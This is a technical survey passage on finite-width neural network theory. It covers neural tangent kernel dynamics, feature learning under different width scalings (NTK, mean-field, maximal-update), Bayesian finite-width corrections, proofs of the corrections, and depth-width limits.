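The average of Θ is proportional to the depth at any width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) later proved in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* that finite width leaves this average unchanged for all scale-invariant activation functions. They also calculated first-order corrections for arbitrary pairs of inputs, which agreed with sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

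Hanin and Nica then calculated the average change in the NTK after one training step on a single example. For inputs whose components have a typical size of one, their theorem implies a relative change of order

η (L²/n) exp(5L/n)

The NTK grows in proportion to the depth L, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/L to keep training stable. The kernel then changes by order L/n per step when L/n is small. Depth thus increases both the kernel's movement during training and its variation between random initializations, and the kernel can't move much unless it also varies considerably between initializations.

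The calculation doesn't quite establish the conjecture that deep, wide networks can learn features from the data, because the label has no effect on the kernel's average change in the first step. Flipping the signs of all the output weights flips the sign of O₃, and both sets of weights are equally likely, so the term that contains the label averages to zero. Labels can still change an individual network's kernel in the first step, and they affect the average after further steps.

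### The dNTK and the quadratic model

Roberts and Yaida start from the same second derivatives but follow them through the layers, as they did with K and V. They expand the change in an output to second order in the step. The new term contains the differential of the NTK, or dNTK:

dΘ(x₀; x₁, x₂) = Σ_μν (∂²f(x₀)/∂θ_μ∂θ_ν) (∂f(x₁)/∂θ_μ) (∂f(x₂)/∂θ_ν)

It measures how far the output bends as the parameters move in the directions that training pushes them. One step on the example x′ changes the NTK by

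ΔΘ(x₁, x₂) = −η [dΘ(x₁; x₂, x′) + dΘ(x₂; x₁, x′)] (f(x′) − y′)

so the sum in the brackets is the O₃ of Dyer and Gur-Ari.

The dNTK is zero in the first layer because the preactivations are linear in that layer's weights and biases. From the second layer on, it has two sources. The first is that weights in different layers multiply one another, so changing one alters the effect of the other. The second is the curvature of the activation function, which adds a contribution proportional to s″. The two-layer linear network has only the first source, and its dNTK is 2f/n.

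The dNTK averages to zero over random draws of the weights because its formula contains an odd number of them. Roberts and Yaida therefore track its correlation with the preactivations, which is of order 1/n. At criticality, the effect of the dNTK on training is proportional to L/n, both for scale-invariant activation functions such as ReLU and for the class that contains tanh. L/n therefore controls both how much random networks differ from one another and how much their representations can change.

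The dNTK doesn't account for all of the change at order 1/n. In the two-layer network that starts from f = 0, the dNTK is initially exactly zero, and the NTK rises only because the dNTK grows during training. Roberts and Yaida include this effect by continuing the expansion to third order in the learning rate, which brings in third derivatives of the output.

#### Features that shift with the parameters

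To show what this kind of learning amounts to, they strip away the network and keep a model with the same structure. In a linear model, f(x) = Σ_j θ_j φ_j(x), the features φ_j are fixed functions of the input, and training only chooses how much weight to give each one. The quadratic model adds products of parameters:

f(x) = Σ_j θ_j φ_j(x) + ½ Σ_jk θ_j θ_k ψ_jk(x)

A small change in θ_j now changes the output in proportion to

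φ_j^E(x) = φ_j(x) + Σ_k θ_k ψ_jk(x)

Roberts and Yaida call φ_j^E an effective feature. It changes whenever the parameters do, and the size of the functions ψ_jk determines by how much. *Representation Learning via Quantum Neural Tangent Kernels* (2021), which uses the same model for quantum machine learning, distinguishes an effective kernel that evolves during training from a fixed "meta kernel", which plays the role of the dNTK.

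The two-layer linear network is such a model. Its effective feature for the output weight a_i is w_i/√n, which equals a hidden neuron's activation up to a constant factor, so a 5 percent change in the activation changes the feature by 5 percent.

Suppose that φ₁ responds to a random mixture of pixels and that ψ₁₂ responds partly to whiskers. If training raises θ₂, feature 1 starts to respond to whiskers too. But training can't give it a response that neither φ₁ nor any of the functions ψ₁k contains, and in a neural network the initial weights determine all of these functions. At this order, the training data only affect how these fixed functions are combined. Describing a network that builds a new feature in several stages, each depending on the last, requires higher-order terms.

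Roberts and Yaida conclude that depth makes deep learning powerful because the flow through the layers provides especially good initial features. In a fully connected network, these initial features can't favor edges or ears, as the pixel-scrambling argument showed.

In the 1/n expansion, the functions ψ_jk are small, so feature learning is weak. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) finds that a quadratic model either behaves like a linear one or has an NTK that changes as fast as the loss, depending on how its terms are scaled. Feature learning is therefore weak in the effective theory because of the scaling, not because the model is quadratic.

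### Bayesian inference selects instead of moving

Gradient descent changes the weights of one random network, whereas Bayesian inference only reweights an ensemble of them. At infinite width, this reweighting can't change the hidden kernels. Aitchison (2019) points out in *Why bigger is not always better* that an infinitely wide Bayesian network therefore can't do transfer learning, in which a representation learned on one task helps with another.

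The labels have less influence on the hidden kernel as the width n grows. Under the random weights, the log-probability of a kernel that differs from K is proportional to −n, while the labels' contribution stays the same. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) keeps the two terms comparable by letting the number of outputs grow with the width, and *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) does so by multiplying the loss by a factor proportional to the width.

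Without such a change, the labels can still shift the average hidden kernel a little at finite width. For one input, the leading shift is

(V/n) × (derivative of the labels' log-probability with respect to the kernel)

The four-point vertex appears here because the labels can only select among kernels that differ between draws.

In 2021, Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues argued in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks* that the leading change in the average hidden kernels has a largely universal form for any Bayesian network with a linear output layer and Gaussian noise on the labels. They worked out this form for deep linear networks, both fully connected and convolutional, and for networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer.

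In the simplest case, a linear network with one hidden layer, one output, linearly independent inputs and no noise, one can calculate the change for two training examples from the multiple-input version of V:

ΔK(x_i, x_j) = (1/n) [ y_i y_j − K(x_i, x_j) ]

The product y_i y_j is +1 for two cats and −1 for a cat and a truck. If the network has 1,000 hidden neurons and both pairs start with K = 0.3, the kernel rises by 0.0007 for the two cats and falls by 0.0013 for the cat and the truck. The hidden layer begins to group photographs by label, which is a tiny amount of feature learning. In a deeper linear network, the change in hidden layer ℓ is ℓ times as large, so it again grows as ℓ/n.

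For a single input equal to 1, this result allows a direct comparison with gradient flow. Bayesian inference changes the mean square of the hidden layer by (y² − 1)/n on average, where y is the target and n is the number of neurons, and gradient flow changes it by half as much. With a target of 3 and 100 neurons, the increases are 8 percent and 4 percent. The two methods agree on the direction of the change and on how it depends on width, but the Bayesian formula doesn't predict the exact size of the change under gradient descent.

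### Large datasets and large steps

A small ratio of depth to width doesn't guarantee that the first correction is accurate. In the Bayesian formula, each entry of the kernel changes by only about 1/n, but the changes follow the pattern of the labels, so they add up across the training set. If the P training inputs are nearly uncorrelated, the kernel's strength along this pattern grows by a factor of about 1 + P/n. With 45,000 examples and a width of 1,000, the correction would be 45 times as large as the quantity it corrects. Correlations between real photographs change this number, but the accuracy still depends on how the width compares with the amount of data as well as with the depth.

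The expansion also assumes that the steps are small enough. Hanin and Nica note that networks trained with large initial learning rates often outperform the predictions of the infinite-width NTK. The two-layer network shows how a large step can break the theory. With a target of zero, one step of ordinary gradient descent gives

f_new = f (1 − ηΘ + η²f²/n)

Θ_new = Θ + (ηf²/n)(ηΘ − 4)

If ηΘ is below 2, the error shrinks from the start and Θ changes by about 1/n in total. If instead η = 1.2 and training starts at Θ = 2 and f = 1, then ηΘ = 2.4. At each step the output changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.4, until f² is a noticeable fraction of n. Θ then drops quickly, ηΘ falls below 2 and the error shrinks to zero.

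For n = 100 the NTK ends at about 1.19, a fall of 41 percent. For n = 10,000 it takes about seven more steps and ends at about 1.22. The change doesn't vanish with width. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, which assumes that the error stays bounded, because here the error grows to about √n. The NTK falls mainly because the weights shrink, so even a 41 percent change in the kernel needn't involve a new feature. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) studies such critical learning rates in quadratic models more generally.

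## Strong feature learning in other wide-network limits, 2018 to 2026

Feature learning is weak in the effective theory because of how the theory scales the network's output and learning rate. Other work uses a different scaling, under which the hidden layers change substantially even at infinite width.

### The two-layer network with a smaller output

Take the linear network with one hidden layer again. Under the NTK scaling, its output was Σ a_i w_i divided by √n, and with 100 neurons the NTK rose by 0.5 percent as the output went from 0 to 1. Now divide the output by a further √n:

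f = (1/n) Σ_i a_i w_i

This makes the gradients smaller, so we multiply the learning rate by n to keep the initial speed of training the same. The rescaled NTK is still Θ = (1/n) Σ (a_i² + w_i²) and starts close to 2, but under gradient flow with target y

df/dt = −Θ (f − y) and dΘ/dt = −4f (f − y)

The second equation no longer has a factor of 1/n, so Θ² − 4f² now stays constant. As f moves from 0 to 1, Θ² rises from 4 to 8 and Θ from 2 to 2.83, however many neurons the network has.

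The products a_i w_i now have to average 1, but they average almost zero at the start, so a typical neuron has to change a lot. Under the NTK scaling they only have to average 1/√n, which a tiny coordinated shift can achieve. Solving the new equations shows that training changes each hidden weight from w_i to about 1.10w_i + 0.46a_i, a typical change of 47 percent.

A single number γ₀ connects the two cases. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, divide the output by γ₀n instead of n and adjust the learning rate to match. The final NTK is then

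Θ = 2 √(1 + γ₀² y²)

With y = 1, this is 2.01 for γ₀ = 0.1, 2.83 for γ₀ = 1 and 6.32 for γ₀ = 3. The NTK scaling corresponds to γ₀ = 1/√n, so training becomes lazier as the network gets wider.

The same calculation works for several inputs. Suppose two photographs start with a kernel of 0 between them, and each has a kernel of 1 with itself. With γ₀ = 1, training raises the hidden kernel between them to 0.37 if both show cats, and lowers it to −0.37 if one shows a cat and the other a truck. Under the NTK scaling with 1,000 neurons, the kernel would change by 0.0005.

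### Mean-field limits

From 2018 on, several groups of mathematicians, among them Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, studied this scaling for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_i a_i s(w_i · x)

They treated each neuron as a particle whose position is given by its weights. During training, a neuron's movement depends on the other neurons only through the error of the network's output, and that output is an average over all the neurons. Physicists call this kind of theory a mean-field theory. As the width grows, the particles approach a smooth distribution, and a partial differential equation describes how training moves it. The distribution can start as a Gaussian and end up concentrated around a few useful directions, so the neurons can learn features even at infinite width.

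Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the weights between two hidden layers form an n × n matrix. Some early extensions gave these weights a variance of 1/n² instead of the usual 1/n, which is so small that training never changes the network's function. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, found a scaling that lets the middle layers learn features while keeping the usual variance.

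### Maximal-update scaling

Yang and Hu let the initial weights and the learning rate of each layer scale with any power of the width n. They discarded the combinations that make signals blow up and those for which training leaves the network's function unchanged. For each remaining combination, training changes the last hidden layer's activations by an amount proportional to n^(−r), where r is zero or positive. They proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the activations and their kernel change during training if r = 0, while the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel if r > 0, as in the NTK scaling, where r = ½.

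The division is sharp only in the limit. At width 10,000, the activations of a network with r = 0.01 would still move 91 percent as far as with r = 0, although the theorem puts that network in the fixed-kernel class. The proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation to the ReLU, and assumes that the depth and the number of training steps stay fixed as the width grows.

The theorem also rules out a limit in which the output changes by a nonlinear function of the error alone, which is the form a higher-order version of the NTK equation would have. So the truncated equations of the effective theory aren't the exact infinite-width limit of any fixed-depth network in this family, though they can still approximate finite networks well.

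Yang and Hu recommend the combination that lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging, and call it the maximal-update parametrization. For ordinary gradient descent, it differs from the NTK scaling as follows.

| Layer | Weight variance, NTK | Learning rate, NTK | Weight variance, maximal-update | Learning rate, maximal-update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | n |
| Middle | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
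| Output | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n |

The entries show only how each quantity scales with the width. Compared with the NTK scaling, only the output layer is initialized differently, with weights √n times smaller. This makes the gradients reaching the earlier layers √n times smaller too, but those layers' learning rates are n times larger, so their activations move √n times as far, by order one instead of order 1/√n.

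Common software uses the same initial variances as the NTK scaling but gives all layers one learning rate. According to Yang and Hu, this rate has to shrink as 1/n to keep a wide network stable, and the limit is again a fixed kernel. In their tests of stability with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/n with the standard settings and stayed constant with theirs. Networks of ordinary width can still learn features with the standard settings, but they gradually lose this ability as width increases.

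Yang and Hu tested the infinite-width limit itself on two tasks that require a good representation. The first was Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, and the second was recognizing handwritten characters from a handful of examples. The infinitely wide feature-learning network did better on each task than both the NTK and finite networks. In Word2Vec, the vectors for American cities and states looked random under the NTK scaling, but under the new scaling the cities separated from the states, more clearly as the width grew.

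They could calculate these limits exactly because, under this scaling, an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer behaves like a small network with as many hidden neurons as inputs and outputs combined. The network with one input and one output from the beginning of this section reduces to two hidden neurons. The experiments are good evidence that a fixed kernel is the wrong limit for these tasks, but most networks in use are nonlinear and have many layers, and calculating their limits takes far more computation.

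### A family of scalings between the two

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, showed that a continuous family connects the two scalings. Yaida required that signals in the hidden layers neither grow nor shrink with width, and that every layer contribute about equally to the NTK. These requirements don't fix the initial size of the output, which leaves one free parameter, s, between 0 and 1.

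Relative to the NTK scaling, one divides the output layer's weight variance by n^s and multiplies the learning rate of all other layers by n^s. The NTK scaling is s = 0 and maximal-update scaling is s = 1. Yaida then calculated how much the NTK changes during training. The direct effect of the dNTK is of order L/n for every s, but the dNTK itself also changes as the network trains, and this contributes an effect of order

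L / n^(1−s)

In the two-layer network, s and γ₀ describe the same choice, since γ₀² = 1/n^(1−s).

For a fixed depth L, the ratio L/n^(1−s) goes to zero as the width n grows unless s = 1, in agreement with Yang and Hu. But if the depth grows in proportion to n^(1−s), the network keeps learning features for any s. Yang and Hu's theorem is compatible with the effective theory of Roberts and Yaida because the theorem holds the depth fixed, while the effective theory lets it grow with the width.

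The choice of s still matters, because differences between random draws depend on L/n. Suppose we want L/n^(1−s) = 0.1 in a tanh network of width 10,000. With s = 0 this takes 1,000 layers, and the last layer's kernel typically varies by about 26 percent from one draw to another. With s = ½ it takes 10 layers, and the kernel varies by about 3 percent. With s between 0 and 1, a network can therefore change moderately during training, depend little on the draw, and still be described by an expansion in a small quantity.

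At s = 1 and fixed depth there is no such small quantity, so every later term in the expansion is as important as the first, and one can't stop after a few. Yaida thought it unlikely that one scaling would be best for all problems, and noted that nobody had yet compared them fairly across tasks and architectures. Greg Yang later pointed out that the same family had appeared in an appendix of his paper with Hu, under the name "uniform parametrization".

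### Self-consistent equations for training

The exact formula for the two-layer network shows what goes wrong with an expansion. For y = 1, expanding it in powers of γ₀² gives

Θ = 2 + γ₀² − γ₀⁴/4 + …

At γ₀ = 1 the first correction gives 3, close to the true 2.83. At γ₀ = 3 it gives 11 instead of 6.32, and including the next term gives −9.25, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The series diverges when γ₀ > 1, so adding more terms won't help.

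Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid the expansion. At infinite width, they describe each hidden layer with two kernels. The feature kernel Φ compares the layer's activations for any two inputs at any two moments of training, and the gradient kernel G does the same for the error signals that travel backward. Multiplying the kernels of neighboring layers and adding up the products gives the NTK. Neither kernel depends on the random draw. All the neurons in a layer behave like independent samples from one distribution, and the preactivation of each follows

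h(t) = u(t) + γ₀ ∫ Σ_α [ e_α(t′) Φ_α(t, t′) + A_α(t, t′) ] g_α(t′) dt′

The first term, u, is the effect of the initial weights. It is Gaussian, and its covariance is the previous layer's feature kernel. The integral adds up the effects of the weight changes over the training time before t. The sum is over the training examples, and each example α contributes in proportion to its error e_α, its similarity Φ_α to the present input, and the signal g_α that reached the neuron from the output. A similar equation describes g.

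The extra term A arises because the forward and backward passes use the same initial weights. After one training step, the activations of one layer contain a signal that came back through the weight matrix W. The next forward pass sends this signal through W again, and part of it returns to the neuron it came from. The older theory of signal propagation neglected this returning signal, an omission that is harmless only at initialization.

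The equations are self-consistent because the kernels and the distribution of neurons determine each other. They can be solved by guessing the kernels, sampling neurons from the resulting distribution, recomputing the kernels and repeating until the kernels stop changing. When γ₀ = 0, the kernels stay fixed during training and the equations reduce to the NTK limit. For small γ₀, the relative change in the NTK is proportional to γ₀²L, which becomes L/n under the NTK scaling, as in the effective theory.

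Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the solution with tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The predicted kernels matched the networks' kernels almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. For a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and γ₀ = 1, the full equations matched the training loss, unlike the fixed NTK, the first correction in γ₀² and the equations without A.

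These problems are small because the method requires a lot of computation. With P examples and T training steps, its running time grows as P³T³, and it takes less computation than training a network only if the width is much larger than PT. For 100 examples and 100 steps, that means far more than 10,000 neurons per layer. The derivation is also not fully rigorous, and it assumes that P and T stay fixed while the width grows. The method is useful for explaining how the hidden layers change, but training the network is usually a faster way to find out how much they change.

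### Finite width around a moving limit

Real networks differ from this limit too. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) expands in powers of 1/n around the infinite-width network that learns features, with feature learning of any strength. Fluctuations pass from layer to layer, as in the recursion for the four-point vertex, and also from earlier to later in training. When a kernel differs slightly from its infinite-width value, it changes the predictions, which then change the kernels.

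In the effective theory, feature learning and variation between draws of the initial weights grow together, but here feature learning can reduce the variation. In the two-layer linear network with 100 neurons, the NTK Θ at initialization typically varies by 10 percent between draws. Training keeps Θ² − 4γ₀²f² constant, so training to an output of f = 1 adds almost the same amount to Θ² in every draw. With γ₀ = 1, this doubles Θ² and halves the relative variation of Θ to 5 percent.

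Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same effect in nonlinear two-layer networks. In deeper networks with strong feature learning, fluctuations in the kernels can accumulate dramatically from layer to layer, but feature learning still improves the kernels' signal-to-noise ratio. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 varied less between random initializations when they were wider or learned features more strongly, as the theory predicts. Narrower networks also trained at a noticeably different speed from wider ones, even after averaging over many networks. The 1/n correction described simple tasks well, but larger datasets and more realistic tasks seemed to need higher-order terms.

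### Bayesian networks with as much data as width

Feature learning can also be strong at large width if the amount of data grows with the width. In a Bayesian network with n neurons per layer and P training examples, the evidence from the labels can matter as much as the random initial weights when P/n stays fixed as both increase. Li and Sompolinsky solved this case for deep linear networks in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020).

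With one hidden layer and one output, the derivation is short. We return to the NTK scaling. For fixed output weights a_i, the network's output is a Gaussian process whose kernel is QK, where K is the usual kernel and Q = (1/n) Σ a_i². Before training, Q is close to 1. The labels make some values of Q more likely than others, and for large n and P without noise the most probable value satisfies

Q² − (1 − P/n) Q − (P/n) r = 0

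where r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P compares the size of the labels with what random networks typically produce. If r = 1, Q stays at 1. If r = 4, with 2,000 examples and 200 neurons, Q rises to about 3.3. The first correction in 1/n would give 1 + (P/n)(r − 1) = 31, so the full equation still works where the amount of data makes the first correction useless.

Pacelli and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear networks in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022). According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), they reduced feature learning to one rescaling of the kernel per layer. Baglioni and colleagues later used a single rescaling for the whole network and still closely matched experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

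It is debatable whether such a rescaling counts as feature learning. Multiplying K by Q scales every similarity equally, so two cats become no more similar relative to a cat and a truck. Without label noise, Q cancels out of the average prediction and affects only the uncertainty. With noisy labels, a larger Q makes the average prediction fit the labels more closely. Aiudi and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, different pairs of image positions have their own rescaling. Such a network can learn which parts of an image matter.

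#### Kernels that change direction

Other Bayesian theories let the labels change the kernel's shape, an effect called kernel adaptation. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer and colleagues, 2024) connects this to criticality. Networks adapt more strongly to the data when their kernels vary more between draws, as in the earlier formula with the four-point vertex. Adaptation also depends on how strongly the layers respond to a change in the kernel and on the size of the error signal that comes back from the output. Because all three factors matter, adaptation isn't greatest at the critical weight variance. Making the output smaller strengthens the error signal and increases adaptation in every hidden layer, although it changes only the last one directly.

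For linear networks, rescaling and adaptation can be two descriptions of the same thing. Stretching the kernel along the pattern of the labels has the same effect on that pattern as multiplying the whole kernel by a number. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the two agree on the training data for a two-layer linear network, except for a contribution from fluctuations, which is the P/n in the middle term of the equation for Q above. Rubin and colleagues' "multi-scale" adaptive theory (2025) includes the leading fluctuations and recovers much of the missing contribution.

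The review recommends kernel rescaling for fully connected networks with standard scaling, and kernel adaptation where networks outperform the corresponding Gaussian process. This division is sensible because a network with a rescaled kernel still generalizes much like the original Gaussian process. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a simple rescaled kernel already explains most of the difference between infinite and finite width, and that adaptive theories should therefore have to improve on this kernel rather than the infinite-width one.

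*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* compares adaptive kernels with fixed ones on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. The adaptive kernels predicted better and closely matched the kernels of trained finite networks. However, *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) points out that adaptive theories expand around an average kernel and assume that fluctuations around it are weak.

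### Tests at practical widths

If wide networks approach a common limit, a learning rate that works for a narrow network should also work for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used this idea to tune large models. They search for good settings on a small model with maximal-update scaling and reuse them on a large one. Settings from a model with 40 million parameters let them train a 6.7-billion-parameter language model that outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size, and the search took 7 percent as much compute as the training. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tested transformers with up to 10 billion parameters and found that the learning rate transferred well in most cases but not all.

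These results are only indirect evidence for a common limit, because two networks can share a best learning rate and still learn different things. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks more directly. They trained networks of many widths with maximal-update scaling and compared their losses, individual predictions and internal representations, using the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one. In the main experiments, the networks saw little or no repeated data.

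| Task | Network | Training | Width at which results became nearly consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18 | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | four passes with altered images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | 4-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

For comparison, the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288. The hidden layers also agreed across widths. In the CIFAR-5m networks, the preactivations started out Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, but their distribution was almost the same at every large width. In the transformers, the attention matrices, which determine how much each word draws on the others, also converged as width grew.

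The effect of width depends largely on the scaling. Vyas and colleagues matched two sets of convolutional networks at width 128 and then made them wider. Under the NTK scaling, the wider networks learned more slowly and their kernels aligned less with the labels. Under maximal-update scaling, the wider networks learned slightly faster and stayed close to one another.

The agreement between narrow and wide networks also weakens with training. On ImageNet and on text, narrow networks matched wide ones at first and then fell behind, and wider networks kept up for longer. A GPT-2 style model trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text showed the same pattern. Averaging many narrow networks didn't close the gap, so random variation between networks isn't the main cause. In a simpler fully connected network with a nearly fixed NTK, narrow versions learned patterns at about the same set of speeds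 as wide ones, but more of the task depended on the slow patterns.

After this much training, the loss approached its wide-network value as a power of the width. The exponents differed between ImageNet and Wikitext-103, and both were far from 1, the value that the leading correction in 1/n predicts for every task. The infinite network that learns features therefore describes practical networks well early in training, but the leading correction doesn't explain the later differences between them.

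Repeating the data made the differences larger. When networks passed over the same 200,000 images many times, their errors on those images did not converge even at the largest widths, although their errors on new images converged. With half of the labels wrong, some averages of narrow networks performed better than averages of wider ones. Vyas and colleagues held the training time fixed as they increased the width, whereas developers of large language models usually increase both.

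## Proofs, deeper limits and transformers, 2021 to 2026

Roberts and Yaida work to a physicist's standard of proof, expanding in 1/n and dropping the terms that ought to be small. They deal mostly with plain fully connected networks, which few people now use for images or text. Since 2021, mathematicians have proved parts of the theory, and other researchers have extended it to networks about as deep as they are wide and to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

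### Proofs at fixed depth

In 2021 Hanin gave a new proof that wide random networks become Gaussian processes, but left finite width to later work. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) then bounded the deviations from that limit using cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. Hanin proved that, at fixed depth and width n, the odd cumulants of the preactivations vanish and those of even order k are at most of order n^(1−k/2). The fourth cumulant is therefore at most of order 1/n, and the sixth at most of order 1/n². The same bounds hold for derivatives of the preactivations with respect to the input.

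Like Roberts and Yaida, Hanin expands in powers of Δ, the deviation of a layer's variance Ĝ from its average, but does so for the average of any smooth function f of a preactivation. The leading correction contains the four-point vertex V and the fourth derivative of f:

E[f(z)] = ⟨f(z)⟩ + (V/8n) ⟨f⁗(z)⟩ + terms of order 1/n²

The angle brackets stand for an average over a Gaussian with the same variance as z. For f = z⁴, the fourth derivative is 24, so the correction is 3V/n, which is the effect of the heavy tails.

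This expansion works only if Δ is small enough, which is the hard part to prove because Ĝ is an average over the previous layer's neurons, and those neurons aren't independent. Hanin shows that their dependence is so weak that the fluctuations of such averages scale with the same powers of n as they would for independent variables.

Different choices of f give recursions for the cumulants. To leading order, each cumulant depends only on cumulants of the same or lower order in the previous layer, so one can solve the recursions one after another. Hanin proves the first, which is Yaida's recursion for V, and works out the next two. For critical networks in the tanh class, Hanin finds that the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants, relative to the matching powers of K, grow as L/n, (L/n)² and (L/n)³.

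Hanin applies the method to gradients as well. For the same class, take the squared gradients of one output with respect to all the first-layer weights, and compare their variance across the weights with the square of their mean. With both quantities averaged over random draws before dividing, the ratio is approximately

C (1 + (8/3)(L/n))

where C depends on the input and the activation function. Hanin concludes that gradients explode or vanish exactly when L/n is large, in the sense that a typical network has very uneven gradients within its first layer. I​t is doubtful that the formula supports this reading. It implies that the average of the squared mean grows by the same factor, 1 + (8/3)(L/n), so the factor cancels if one compares the variance with the squared mean of the same draws. At this order, what grows with L/n is the difference in overall gradient size from one draw to another.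 That still makes it hard to choose a learning rate in advance, but anyone can measure the overall size after drawing the weights.

The constants in these theorems may depend on the depth, so the theorems don't cover the case where L is comparable to n. Hanin conjectures that if L and n grow together at a fixed ratio, each preactivation of a critical network has a limiting distribution that depends only on the ratio and the activation function.

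### Depth and width growing together

Hanin and Nica had already found such a limit for one input and activation functions like the ReLU. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) rederives it by treating depth as time. The random factors from successive layers build up into geometric Brownian motion, which gives the same distribution of signal sizes.

Two inputs are harder to analyze than one. In an ordinary ReLU network, every layer raises the correlation between them by an amount that doesn't shrink as the width grows. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, the correlation therefore reaches one after a vanishing fraction of the layers. Li and colleagues simulated 8,192 networks, each with 150 layers of 150 neurons, on inputs whose correlation started at 0.3. The correlation approached one even faster than the infinite-width theory predicts. The random changes from layer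 to layer shrink as the correlation nears one, so a pair of inputs that gets close by chance tends to stay close.

#### Reshaping the activation function

A useful limit requires each layer to become closer to linear as the network gets wider. Li and colleagues use an activation function with slope 1 + c₊/√n for positive z and 1 + c₋/√n for negative z, where n is the width. With c₊ = 0 and c₋ = −1, the negative slope is 0.9 at width 100 and 0.99 at width 10,000.

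The difference between the slopes must shrink as n^(−p), with p exactly ½. The pull toward a correlation of one is proportional to the square of this difference, so the total pull over a number of layers proportional to n is of order n^(1−2p). If p is below ½, the total pull grows without limit and the correlation goes straight to one, while if p is above ½, the total pull vanishes and the network behaves like a linear one.

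At p = ½, the correlation ρ follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which combines a steady drift with random steps. With t = ℓ/n,

dρ = [ν(ρ) − ½ρ(1 − ρ²)] dt + (1 − ρ²) dB

ν(ρ) = ((c₊ − c₋)²/2π) [√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ]

Here dB is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. Only ν depends on the activation function; the other terms come from finite width and are present even in a linear network. Suppose ρ starts at 0.3, the slopes are those above, and the network has a tenth as many layers as neurons per layer. The average change in ρ is then less than 0.01, but the typical random change is about 0.29. This holds for 10 layers of 100 neurons and for 1,000 layers of 10,000 neurons. In simulations of shaped networks, the SDE closely matched the whole distribution of ρ, but an equation without the random steps matched it poorly.

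Smooth activation functions need a similar change. Li and colleagues replace s(z) with a√n s(z/(a√n)), where s has slope one at zero and a is a constant. The signal can then explode at a finite depth-to-width ratio if ¾s″(0)² + s‴(0) is positive. For tanh this number is −2, so the signal does not explode. A critical tanh network reaches the same regime without reshaping. Its kernel falls as 1/(2ℓ), so when the depth is comparable to the width n, its preactivations are of order 1/√n and tanh is as close to linear as the shaped function.

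#### Which first-order predictions survive

The ratio L/n is still the quantity that matters, and the average signal size in a critical ReLU network is still exactly constant. The linear growth of the relative variance, 5L/n for ReLU, is now only the first term of an exponential. The output is no longer nearly Gaussian, because the scale of the signal stays random however wide the network is.

Deep tanh networks preserve angles only at infinite width. At finite width, their nearly linear layers change the correlation between two inputs in the same random steps as the layers of a linear network. After 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, the correlation between two initially perpendicular inputs has a standard deviation of about √0.05, or 0.22, around zero. A given network therefore noticeably changes the angle between images of a cat and a truck, and its random weights determine whether the angle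 grows or shrinks.

This limit can't be reduced to a kernel, because the covariances of different pairs of inputs influence one another's random steps. It also requires new weights in every layer, and Li and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply to recurrent networks. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* points out that at infinite width, signals in a recurrent network behave as if the network had independent weights at every step, so infinite-width theory doesn't distinguish it from a feedforward network.

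### Diagrams for finite-width corrections

The algebra of finite-width corrections gets long quickly, and several groups have used diagrams to organize it. Dyer and Gur-Ari had proved their diagram rule only in special cases. *On Infinite-Width Hypernetworks* (2020) proves how one family of averages involving higher derivatives scales with width.

Other researchers borrowed more directly from particle physics. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) adds a term proportional to f⁴ to the action of a Gaussian process, where f is the network's output, and uses standard Feynman rules to calculate averages. A sixth-order term was negligible in its experiments. In *The edge of chaos* (2021), infinitely many "cactus" diagrams contribute to the leading correction, so they all have to be summed.

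*Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (2023) uses diagrams based on the step from one layer to the next. A double wavy line stands for Δ_j, the amount by which neuron j's contribution to Ĝ differs from its average. Every double wavy line must end in a blob, which stands for an average over the previous layer. A blob attached to a single such line is zero because Δ_j averages to zero.

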